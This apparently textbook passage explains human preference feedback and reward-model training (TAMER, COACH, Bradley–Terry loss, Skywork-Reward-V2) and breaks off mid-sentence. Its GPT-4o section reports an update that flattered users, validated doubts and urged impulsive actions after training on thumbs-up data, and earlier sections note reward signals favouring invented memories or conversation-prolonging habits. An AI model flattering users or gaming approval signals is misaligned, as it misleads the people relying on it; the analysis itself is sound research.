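Ranking several responses at once takes less reading than comparing them in pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and judging those pairs one at a time would mean reading 72 texts instead of nine. But nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits of information, about as much as 18 separate yes-or-no answers. Rankings also hide inconsistent preferences. Someone who would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons has to reverse at least one of those choices to produce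 a ranking, and the developer never learns about the inconsistency.

Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison cannot, but developers often convert ratings into comparisons. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024) converts the ratings in HelpSteer2, whose raters score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, by taking the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. This conversion cancels out a rater's habit of marking everything low, but it gives a 4 against a 1 the same label as a 4 against a 3, and it ignores the other four scores.

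Asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another captures some of the gap between the answers. Suppose three people find answer A slightly better than B and one person finds B much better. A wins the vote three to one, but if "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 5, B wins five to three. However, the developer chooses these weights, and two people may describe the same strength of preference differently.

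Raters should have separate buttons for ties and abstentions, because judging two responses equal is different from being unable to judge them. A rater with no medical training might mark two near-identical summaries as a tie but abstain from comparing two dosage recommendations. Pressing either button is also the fastest way to finish a difficult comparison, so a developer who pays per item should expect some raters to overuse them.

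Written critique is the only form in the table that lets the doctor explain why they prefer B. But it takes minutes, while a choice takes seconds, and developers have to convert the text into a score or a rule, though they can use a language model for this. People also can't always explain their judgements, and when they can't, approval or disapproval is much easier to give than advice, as Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

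### Live approval in TAMER

In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a person watches a program learn and presses one key when it does well and another when it does badly. The program keeps an estimate Ĥ(s, a) of how much approval the trainer would give for action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. When the trainer presses a key, the program moves its estimate closer to the signal. It leaves the estimate unchanged when the trainer presses neither key, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and left.

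Most reinforcement learning algorithms must determine which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. In TAMER, the human trainer does this instead. A decent Tetris player disapproves of a badly placed piece immediately, long before it leads to a loss, so the program can choose actions for the immediate approval they bring, without adding up future rewards.

Reaction time is still a problem in fast tasks. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The program acts about every 0.15 seconds, but people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, so TAMER divides each feedback signal among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

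In one experiment, nine people trained Tetris programs by giving live approval. The programs learned quickly but didn't become as good as those trained by some other methods. On the trainers' third attempt, after two for practice, the programs cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched directly for good strategies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further.

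Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so that the same action earns less approval later. They didn't test the idea.

### Approval depends on how good the learner already is

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test it. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers told trainers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

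Each dog was scripted to do two runs at its usual level (bad, alright or good) and then take the same safe detour. Participants gave the first step of that last run average feedback of +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. Whether they approved of the same step in the same place depended on what the dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

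$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. V is the total it can expect if it follows π from s onwards. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than what the learner usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of about +1 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. The advantage of whichever action the learner settles on shrinks towards zero, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

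The advantage formula doesn't match people's feedback exactly. A dog that has always taken the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so its advantage is zero, yet people punished that dog about as much as the one that had got worse. They may have been comparing the step with the route they were supposed to teach as well as with the dog's habits. The experiment is good evidence that approval depends on the learner's history, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage formula.

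Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), takes approval as a correction to the current policy. In its simplest form, a signal f for action a changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that state and negative feedback makes it less likely. If f equals Q, this is the standard update for raising expected reward. Subtracting V doesn't change its average direction, because V is the same for every action and

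$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V(s)=V(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0.$$

The policy's action probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A trainer who reports advantages therefore pushes the policy in the right direction on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges with this kind of feedback. This version keeps a fading record of recent actions so that one reaction can affect several of them. Real trainers can only guess the policy from the behavior they see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), they could send only −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of an advantage but not its size.

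Treating approval as a fixed reward can undo what a learner has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still in front of a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower measurement of how good staying was, so its estimate for staying fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. COACH also learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, one of the researchers did all the training and, for the two harder behaviours, used techniques that TAMER wasn't built to support.

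Something similar could happen with scores for chatbot responses collected over a year. A response that earned 5 out of 5 from people used to a weak model may earn 3 once they are used to a better one, and pooling the two scores gives the reward model contradictory labels for responses of equal quality. Side-by-side comparisons should suffer less from this, because the rater judges both responses at the same time by the same standard.

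### Two populations behind one 60–40 split

Comparisons have a different limitation, because they can't always show why raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A in the headache example and 40% choose B. The split could mean that the public contains two camps, or that everyone leans slightly towards A and changes their mind from day to day. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a developer can't distinguish these cases using anonymous forced choices, no matter how many they collect.

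Suppose that in one population, 60 of every 100 people always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, while in another, every person chooses A with probability 0.6 each time they are asked. A developer who collects one answer per person gets 60% for A from both populations. Two raters picked at random also disagree 48% of the time in both (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the first population needs two kinds of answer and the second needs only one, the developer can't tell from these data which case applies. Any rule that uses only such data must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

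The general result needs three quantities for each question. Code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let m be one rater's average answer if the developer could ask again and again. Then:

- μ is the average of m over all raters, or the overall lean towards A.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers in which the rater has no preference.

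Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference who must choose tosses a fair coin. The chance of seeing a vote for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which contains neither τ nor α. A 60–40 split gives μ = 0.2 and nothing more. The proof shows precisely which values remain possible:

$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

When μ = 0.2, between 0% and 80% of the answers could be random. If none are random, τ could range from 0, when people waver, to 0.96, when they split into two camps.

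### What repeated questions and an abstain option add

Asking each person the same question twice is enough to tell the two populations apart. People in the two camps never change their answer, while those who waver give two different answers 48% of the time.

The reasoning extends to mixtures. For a rater with average answer m, two independent answers have an average product of m². Averaged over all raters, that product is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. Answers from two different raters have an average product of just μ². Since two answers coded +1 or −1 differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, it follows that

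$$D_{\text{different raters}}-D_{\text{same rater}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where D is the rate of disagreement. For the two camps the difference is 0.48 − 0 = 0.48, so τ = 0.96. For the people who waver it is zero.

Repeating a question still can't reveal how many raters have no preference. Imagine a third population in which 20 people in every 100 always want A and the other 80 don't care. If the developer forces everyone to choose, the 80 split evenly and the result is again 60–40. The repeated answers would look the same if those 80 sincerely preferred A on some days and B on others. An abstain option can distinguish these cases, because people who don't care will use it and people who keep changing their minds won't. But an abstain option alone can't distinguish people with fixed preferences from people who waver, since neither group abstains. Saravanan and colleagues prove that combining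 repeated questions with an abstain option determines all three quantities.

| Measurement | Two camps | Everyone wavers | Most don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A when forced | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two different raters disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One rater disagrees with own earlier answer | 0% | 48% | 40% |
| Raters abstain when allowed | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Measuring this for a single question takes many answers. The paper gives the number of answers that is enough to decide correctly whether a developer should average the answers, personalise the response or ask for more information. If the true τ and α for one question lie 0.1 from the cut-offs between these decisions, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of error, the formulas give about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single answers and 1,000 answers with an abstain option. These figures come from general inequalities, and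 fewer answers would often be enough. In the paper's simulations, 512 single anonymous answers per question and up to 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough for reliable decisions, but the simulated cases lay well apart. Averaging over many questions of one type is more affordable. The average gap between the two disagreement rates then gives the average τ for that type, but not the τ for any one question.

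All the data in the paper are synthetic, and real raters will break some of its assumptions. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to look consistent, which makes wavering look like lasting disagreement. People without a preference may pick the longer response or the one on the left instead of choosing at random with equal probability, and then even μ is wrong. Some will abstain to save effort. Lasting disagreement can also have causes other than values. A rater who consistently misreads the instructions will contribute to τ, as will someone with a considered minority view.

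### Reading preferences from behaviour

Implicit feedback costs the developer almost nothing to gather, because users produce it anyway. It also comes from people with real needs, such as treating a headache or writing a letter. But to turn their behaviour into labels, the developer needs a theory of why they behaved that way.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fall between explicit and implicit feedback, because they are judgements but users volunteer them. A thumbs-up is usually labelled 1 and a thumbs-down 0, and a reward model can learn to predict the probability of a 1. But the users who click may be few and unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people receive the kind answer A, another 1,000 receive the careful answer B, and 600 in each group are satisfied. If 5% of A's satisfied readers feel warmly enough to click thumbs-up and only 2% of B's do, A collects 30 thumbs-up and B collects 12.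 People also click because an answer agrees with them or arrived quickly.

If a user edits a draft before sending it, the developer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original. This works when the user has removed a clumsy sentence. But the user may instead have added a memory that the model that wrote the draft couldn't have known, such as a colleague's father teaching them to fish. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to favour invented memories. An unedited draft is also ambiguous, since the user may have liked it or thrown it away.

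When a user rephrases a question, a developer can treat the previous answer as a failure, either by labeling it 0 or by pairing it as the loser with the answer that finally satisfied the user. But people also rephrase because their first attempt was unclear, or because a good answer made them curious about something related. The problem is worst for refusals, because users often reword a dangerous request after the model refuses it, and if the model then complies, the refusal is recorded as the loser.

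Conversation length is an unclear sign of satisfaction. Users may continue because they are enjoying the conversation or because the model keeps failing to help, and they may stop because the answer was complete or because it was useless. A patient who reads answer A and goes back to sleep looks satisfied, even if the answer missed that ibuprofen was causing the headaches. A developer who rewards longer conversations will also reward any habit that prolongs them, such as ending every reply with a question.

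Randomly assigning responses to users solves part of this problem. Differences between users average out, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from the response. But the developer still doesn't know whether the response caused that behaviour by being good or for some other reason.

### Gaze

Two other candidates are the time a person spends looking at a word and the time they take to choose, which some reward models use as an input. A long look may show interest, but it may also show that the word is rare, that the sentence is badly written or that the reader thinks it is false. In PreferRead, the reading dataset described earlier, people re-read the response they went on to choose more than the one they rejected. But people could also re-read a response because it confused them.

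Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' method, GazeReward, gives a reward model estimates of how a reader would look at each word. The estimates came from two existing neural networks trained on earlier recordings of people reading English, not from recordings of people reading the responses. One network predicted total reading time, and the other predicted five measures, including the length of the first look and the share of readers who would look at the word at all. A small added network converted these figures into the format that the reward model uses for words. The researchers then either placed the converted figures in front of the text or added them to the representation of each word.

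The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 and Mistral, with and without the gaze data, on about 6,000 response pairs from each of two datasets. They measured how often each model scored the preferred response higher. The table gives the best result among the methods of adding gaze data.

| Base model | OASST1, without gaze | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, without gaze | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
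|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Every way of adding gaze improved the average score over three training runs on both datasets. The paper's headline gains of over 10% are relative improvements; the largest, 17%, is a rise of 9.1 percentage points. The scores without gaze were weak, given that guessing would score 50%. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench, two of the three models without gaze scored below 50%. The HelpSteer2 test set has only 364 pairs, so any single score has a margin of error of about five points either way.

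It is also unclear whether the gain has anything to do with preferences. The predicted gaze is calculated from the same text that the reward model receives, so it can't contain information about any particular reader. It may still help the model learn, because a network trained on reading data has already learned which words are hard or important, and 6,000 pairs are too few to learn everything from scratch. The comparison with a plain reward model can't show whether attaching any other trained network would help as much. Using predicted gaze from the wrong text would be a useful test, and so would recording real readers, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest as future work. They also leave open whether a more accurate reward model of this kind leads to a better language model.

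### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user feedback happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

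OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

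A useful feedback signal can make training favour flattery if it gets too much weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.5 higher overall. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores 0.25 higher, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights, and it called its account an early assessment, so how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem remains uncertain.

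Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that had learned to earn approval would be expected to pass. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results, released the update, and later said that this was the wrong call.

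A shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help when users tire of flattery, but it wouldn't reveal bad advice about ibuprofen if the patient stayed grateful for it for years. The later post's commitments seem better aimed at the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the user numbers look good.

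### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what the data must decide. A single average score, separate scores for different groups and a rule for when to ask a clarifying question each need different data.
2. Check that the rater can see what matters. If the important fact is medical, hire a doctor or supply the fact before adjusting the form.
3. Start with pairwise comparisons and offer "equally good" and "can't judge" as separate options. Add ratings if it matters whether both responses are bad, and collect written reasons on a sample.
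4. For each main type of question, give several hundred pairs to two people, and ask one of them again a week or two later with the responses in the opposite order. If people disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, take more judgements per pair and average them. If they disagree with each other much more, find out who disagrees before averaging anything. With 500 pairs, the difference between the two rates is accurate to about six percentage points.
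5. Store the rater's identity, the instructions, the date and the version of the model with every judgement.
6. Use behaviour to find conversations worth reading. Before making it part of the reward, have people judge a random sample of those conversations for accuracy and harm as well as for satisfaction, and keep at least one test that doesn't depend on user approval.

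## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters compare thousands of responses, but reinforcement learning needs scores for millions that nobody has judged. Developers therefore fit a neural network to the comparisons, adjusting it until the differences between its scores predict which responses raters choose.

### From text to a score

The network is usually a language model with its last layer changed. As it reads a prompt and a response, it builds up a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. The new last layer turns the hidden state into a score:

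$$r_\theta(x,y)=w^{\top}h_\theta(x,y)$$

Here h is the hidden state after the last token of the response, and w is a list of weights of the same length as h. θ stands for everything training can adjust, which normally includes the whole network as well as w.

The developer has no correct scores to train on, because raters only made choices. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about a choice. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

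$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Training minimises the average over the dataset:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

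Suppose the model gives 1.2 to the careful answer B in the headache example and 0.4 to the kind answer A. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of choosing B is about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the rater is the doctor, who chooses B, and −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if the rater is the patient, who chooses A.

Writing d for the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, the gradient of the loss is

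$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.31 for the doctor's label and 0.69 for the patient's. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most influence, and mistaken labels are often among them. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, a mistaken label pushes the scores 19 times as hard as a correct one.

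### What happens when raters split

If a share p of raters choose one response and the rest choose the other, the expected loss for that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals the real share p. The best gap is then log(p/(1 − p)). For a 73–27 split, this gap is about 0.99 and the expected loss is about 0.58. A larger network or more data cannot reduce that loss, because it comes from the split itself. The best gap is the same whether the 27% made mistakes or wanted something different.

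A model can do worse than this floor by being too confident. With a gap of 3, the expected loss for the same pair is 0.86, higher than the 0.69 from giving both responses equal scores. Accuracy doesn't show the problem, because a model with any positive gap predicts the majority's favourite and is right 73% of the time.

### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 4 to the score of every response to the headache question would leave every predicted probability unchanged, as would adding any other constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. So if a condolence letter scores 5.2 and a headache answer scores 1.2, the comparisons give no reason to think the letter is better. The level of the scores depends on the network's initial weights and on how training on one prompt changes its scores for others.

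Adding c(x) doesn't change the best policy under the standard RLHF objective. It multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which the normalising constant Z(x) cancels. *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes by Liu, points out that it can still change how training proceeds. It also matters when somebody compares scores across prompts. A developer who discards every response with a score below 2 would lose the headache answer and keep the letter for no good reason.

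To compare scores across prompts, the developer needs a further assumption. For example, they can subtract the average score of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, so that zero means "as good as usual". The scores are then comparable only if the reference policy is equally good on every prompt, but it may well write better letters than medical advice.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy in tasks where the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish this reward from one that gives a point for every step, under which the best policy is never to reach the goal.

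### Starting model, rankings and passes

A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy's supervised version already represents the kind of text it will score. A stronger model may detect errors that this copy misses, but it takes more compute to run on every response during training. The choice of starting model affected scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million comparisons and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 with 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 85.8, so changing the model family made almost as much difference as a thirteenfold increase in size.

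When raters rank several responses, researchers usually turn each ranking into pairs. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. If the pairs are scattered through the dataset, the model trains on each response eight times per pass, and one person's ranking counts as 36 independent judgements. Keeping the pairs from one ranking in the same batch and averaging their losses avoids both problems. It also takes less compute, because the network processes each response only once.

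One pass through the data is a common choice because most pairs have only one label, and a network that sees the same pair repeatedly can memorise that label and widen the gap between the two scores without limit, even if the next rater would have chosen differently. Liu and colleagues used one pass in their development runs. If raters typically split 73–27 and the training loss falls well below 0.58, the network is memorising individual votes. Further passes are worth trying on a small dataset, as long as the loss on held-out comparisons keeps falling.

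Liu and colleagues also raised the batch size from 256 to 10,240 comparisons for their final runs. They saw no change in final performance, but training converged faster and used about 35% less compute.

### Margins and soft labels

The ordinary loss gives "much better" and "slightly better" the same label. If raters reported how strongly they preferred a response, the developer can subtract a margin m from the gap:

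$$-\log\sigma(d-m)$$

A large margin m for "much better" and a small one for "slightly better" require the model to put a wider gap between the scores when the winner is clear. In the headache example, a margin of 1 raises the loss for the doctor's choice from 0.37 to 0.80. But the gap no longer gives a choice probability. If every label has a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap for a 73–27 split is 1.64 instead of 0.99. Margins therefore suit only data in which raters said how strong their preference was.

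The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), uses another kind of margin, which stops training from widening the gap d once it reaches 1. This protects against memorising labels, but Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that it also prevents the model from learning very large differences.

Soft labels help when several people have judged the same pair. If μ is the share that chose the first response, the loss becomes

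$$-\mu\log\sigma(d)-(1-\mu)\log\sigma(-d)$$

where d is now the first response's score minus the second's. Knox and colleagues use the same formula for ties, with μ = 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. A soft label gives the same average gradient as a separate comparison for every vote, so its advantage there is mainly computational. It changes the result if the developer also moves the labels away from 0 and 1. Three votes out of three would otherwise push the gap towards infinity. Adding half a vote to each side gives μ = 0.875 and a best gap of 1.95, which is more reasonable after three votes.

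Developers should leave abstentions out of the loss, since half a vote for each response would turn them into ties.

### A separate scale for each pair

Hong and colleagues wanted reward models to learn differences in strength without asking raters for them. Their loss gives every comparison its own scale τ:

$$-\tau\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\tau}\right)+\rho\,\tau,\qquad \tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}$$

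At each step, the algorithm finds the τ that minimises this expression for the current gap, then updates the network. The constant ρ, which is negative in the useful range, controls how readily τ grows.

The paper analyses a pair whose true share p is known. The best gap is τ log(p/(1 − p)), where τ is at its minimum when the vote is close and at its maximum when the vote is lopsided. If τ can range from 0.1 to 5 and ρ is −0.3, a 73–27 split gets a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss, and a 95–5 split gets 14.7, compared with 2.9.

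In practice p is unknown and the pair has a single label, so the best τ depends only on the size of the gap the network already predicts. The method therefore adds no information about how strong the preference in that pair is. It acts as a differently shaped loss that pushes less on small correct gaps and keeps pushing on large ones. The table shows how hard one label pushes the scores apart, using ρ = −0.3 for the adaptive loss.

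| Current gap in favour of the chosen response | Ordinary loss | Margin of 1 | Hinge loss | Adaptive scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.09 |

This can help if the network has learned from similar pairs which differences are large. It can also amplify a wrong prediction, since the network's own confidence sets the scale.

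Hong and colleagues tested the adaptive loss on three simulated robots, using labels calculated from the true reward. With the best settings for each method, the adaptive loss raised the policies' total true reward from 2,724 to 2,875 for HalfCheetah, from 2,918 to 3,177 for Ant and from 1,325 to 1,692 for Hopper, though the reward models' accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the policy's reward. When the researchers chose the most accurate ordinary reward model for Hopper, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 93.2% against 92.1%, but the policy's reward fell to 745. With the adaptive loss, the reward fell less, to 1,135.

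The results are weak evidence about human disagreement, because no people gave the labels. A version for language models did use human comparisons and also performed better, with Claude 2 as the judge. But the method needs three extra settings, and the researchers had to search carefully for a good ρ. Liu and colleagues also evaluated published reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B and found that the original scored higher on average than all the variants with modified losses. That covers only one family of models, but it suggests that a developer with limited time should check the data before changing the loss.

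### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues took that approach in Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models released in July 2025. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and concentrated on the comparison data. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, over 99% of them containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the judgement was, and what a good response needed. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decisions themselves. Language models labelled other pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

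In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. They then searched for new pairs to label that resembled those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each correct prediction with probability p.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-checked pairs. Public pairs qualified if their original label matched this model's prediction and also matched either the language models' judgement or the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage.

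The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier models. Human work seems to have been crucial, since in one round human filtering raised the average by 2.3 points and filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

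The new reward model also improved policy training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability after training with it, compared with 34.4 after training with the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model.

To test the labelling methods, the researchers relabelled human-checked pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
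|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Every method did worse on subjective pairs, and the real difference is probably larger. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the table includes only subjective pairs that someone could decide. The original labels also came from people who could use language models, which favours methods that combine human and model judgments. The table measures how well a method reproduces the labels from this team's procedure, which for subjective pairs may differ from what users want.

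Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of the 14 million pairs that the filters rejected and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the reversals, so many of the public labels were probably wrong. But here too, some of the reversed labels may have recorded sincere minority preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that their protocol may not capture these fully.

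In early experiments, they also mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, and the reward models tended to learn superficial patterns, such as the format of the text. This may be because when one rater prefers a short answer and another prefers the long one, the gradients from their labels push the scores in opposite directions and largely cancel. Features that happen to correlate with winning responses in the rest of the data, such as bullet points, then have more influence on the score. The problem diminished when each pair came with a written description of what the rater wanted, which supplies some of the hidden context. The researchers published no figures for these experiments and describe the findings as under-studied.

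### When raters miss what matters

The Bradley–Terry model treats a near-even vote as evidence that two responses are about equally good. In the headache example, raters might instead split evenly because few of them reached the paragraph about ibuprofen. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a preprint from July 2026, separates these cases by writing the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

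Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after careful study. β measures how strongly that difference affects the rater's choice, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for the response on the left. When η is zero, an even vote can mean that either Δ or β is zero.

A constant β only stretches or compresses the fitted scores, but if β varies between comparisons, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose responses A, B and C have true qualities 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to see, so A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but with equally many votes for each pair, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A.

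The model ranks B first because it fits a single set of scores to all three comparisons. In log-odds, the direct comparison puts A ahead of B by 0.4. But B leads C by 2.0 and A leads C by only 0.4, which indirectly puts B ahead of A by 1.6. No set of scores can match both gaps, so the fitted scores are a compromise that puts B ahead of A.

More votes of the same kind don't solve this. Xing proves that any proposed set of qualities can fit the observed choices exactly if the biases are free to vary from pair to pair. Even when attention is known and there is no bias, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows roughly with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. Highlighting the ibuprofen paragraph for the rater would usually cost less than collecting the extra labels.

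Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If each model had a single true score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would sum to zero, apart from noise. About 4.2% of the variation didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% expected from noise. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

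That is evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry model, but only weak evidence for limited attention. The votes combine many people and prompts, and mixing different tastes can also produce such loops. The misfit is also small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. A single score seems a good approximation for ranking whole models. The example with A, B and C is more worrying for individual responses, where one hidden error can decide which is better.

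Response times might help to separate close calls from overlooked differences. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But these people were looking for a visible difference, whereas a rater who never notices the warning about ibuprofen may choose quickly and confidently.

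### Judging decisions or results

When raters compare clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

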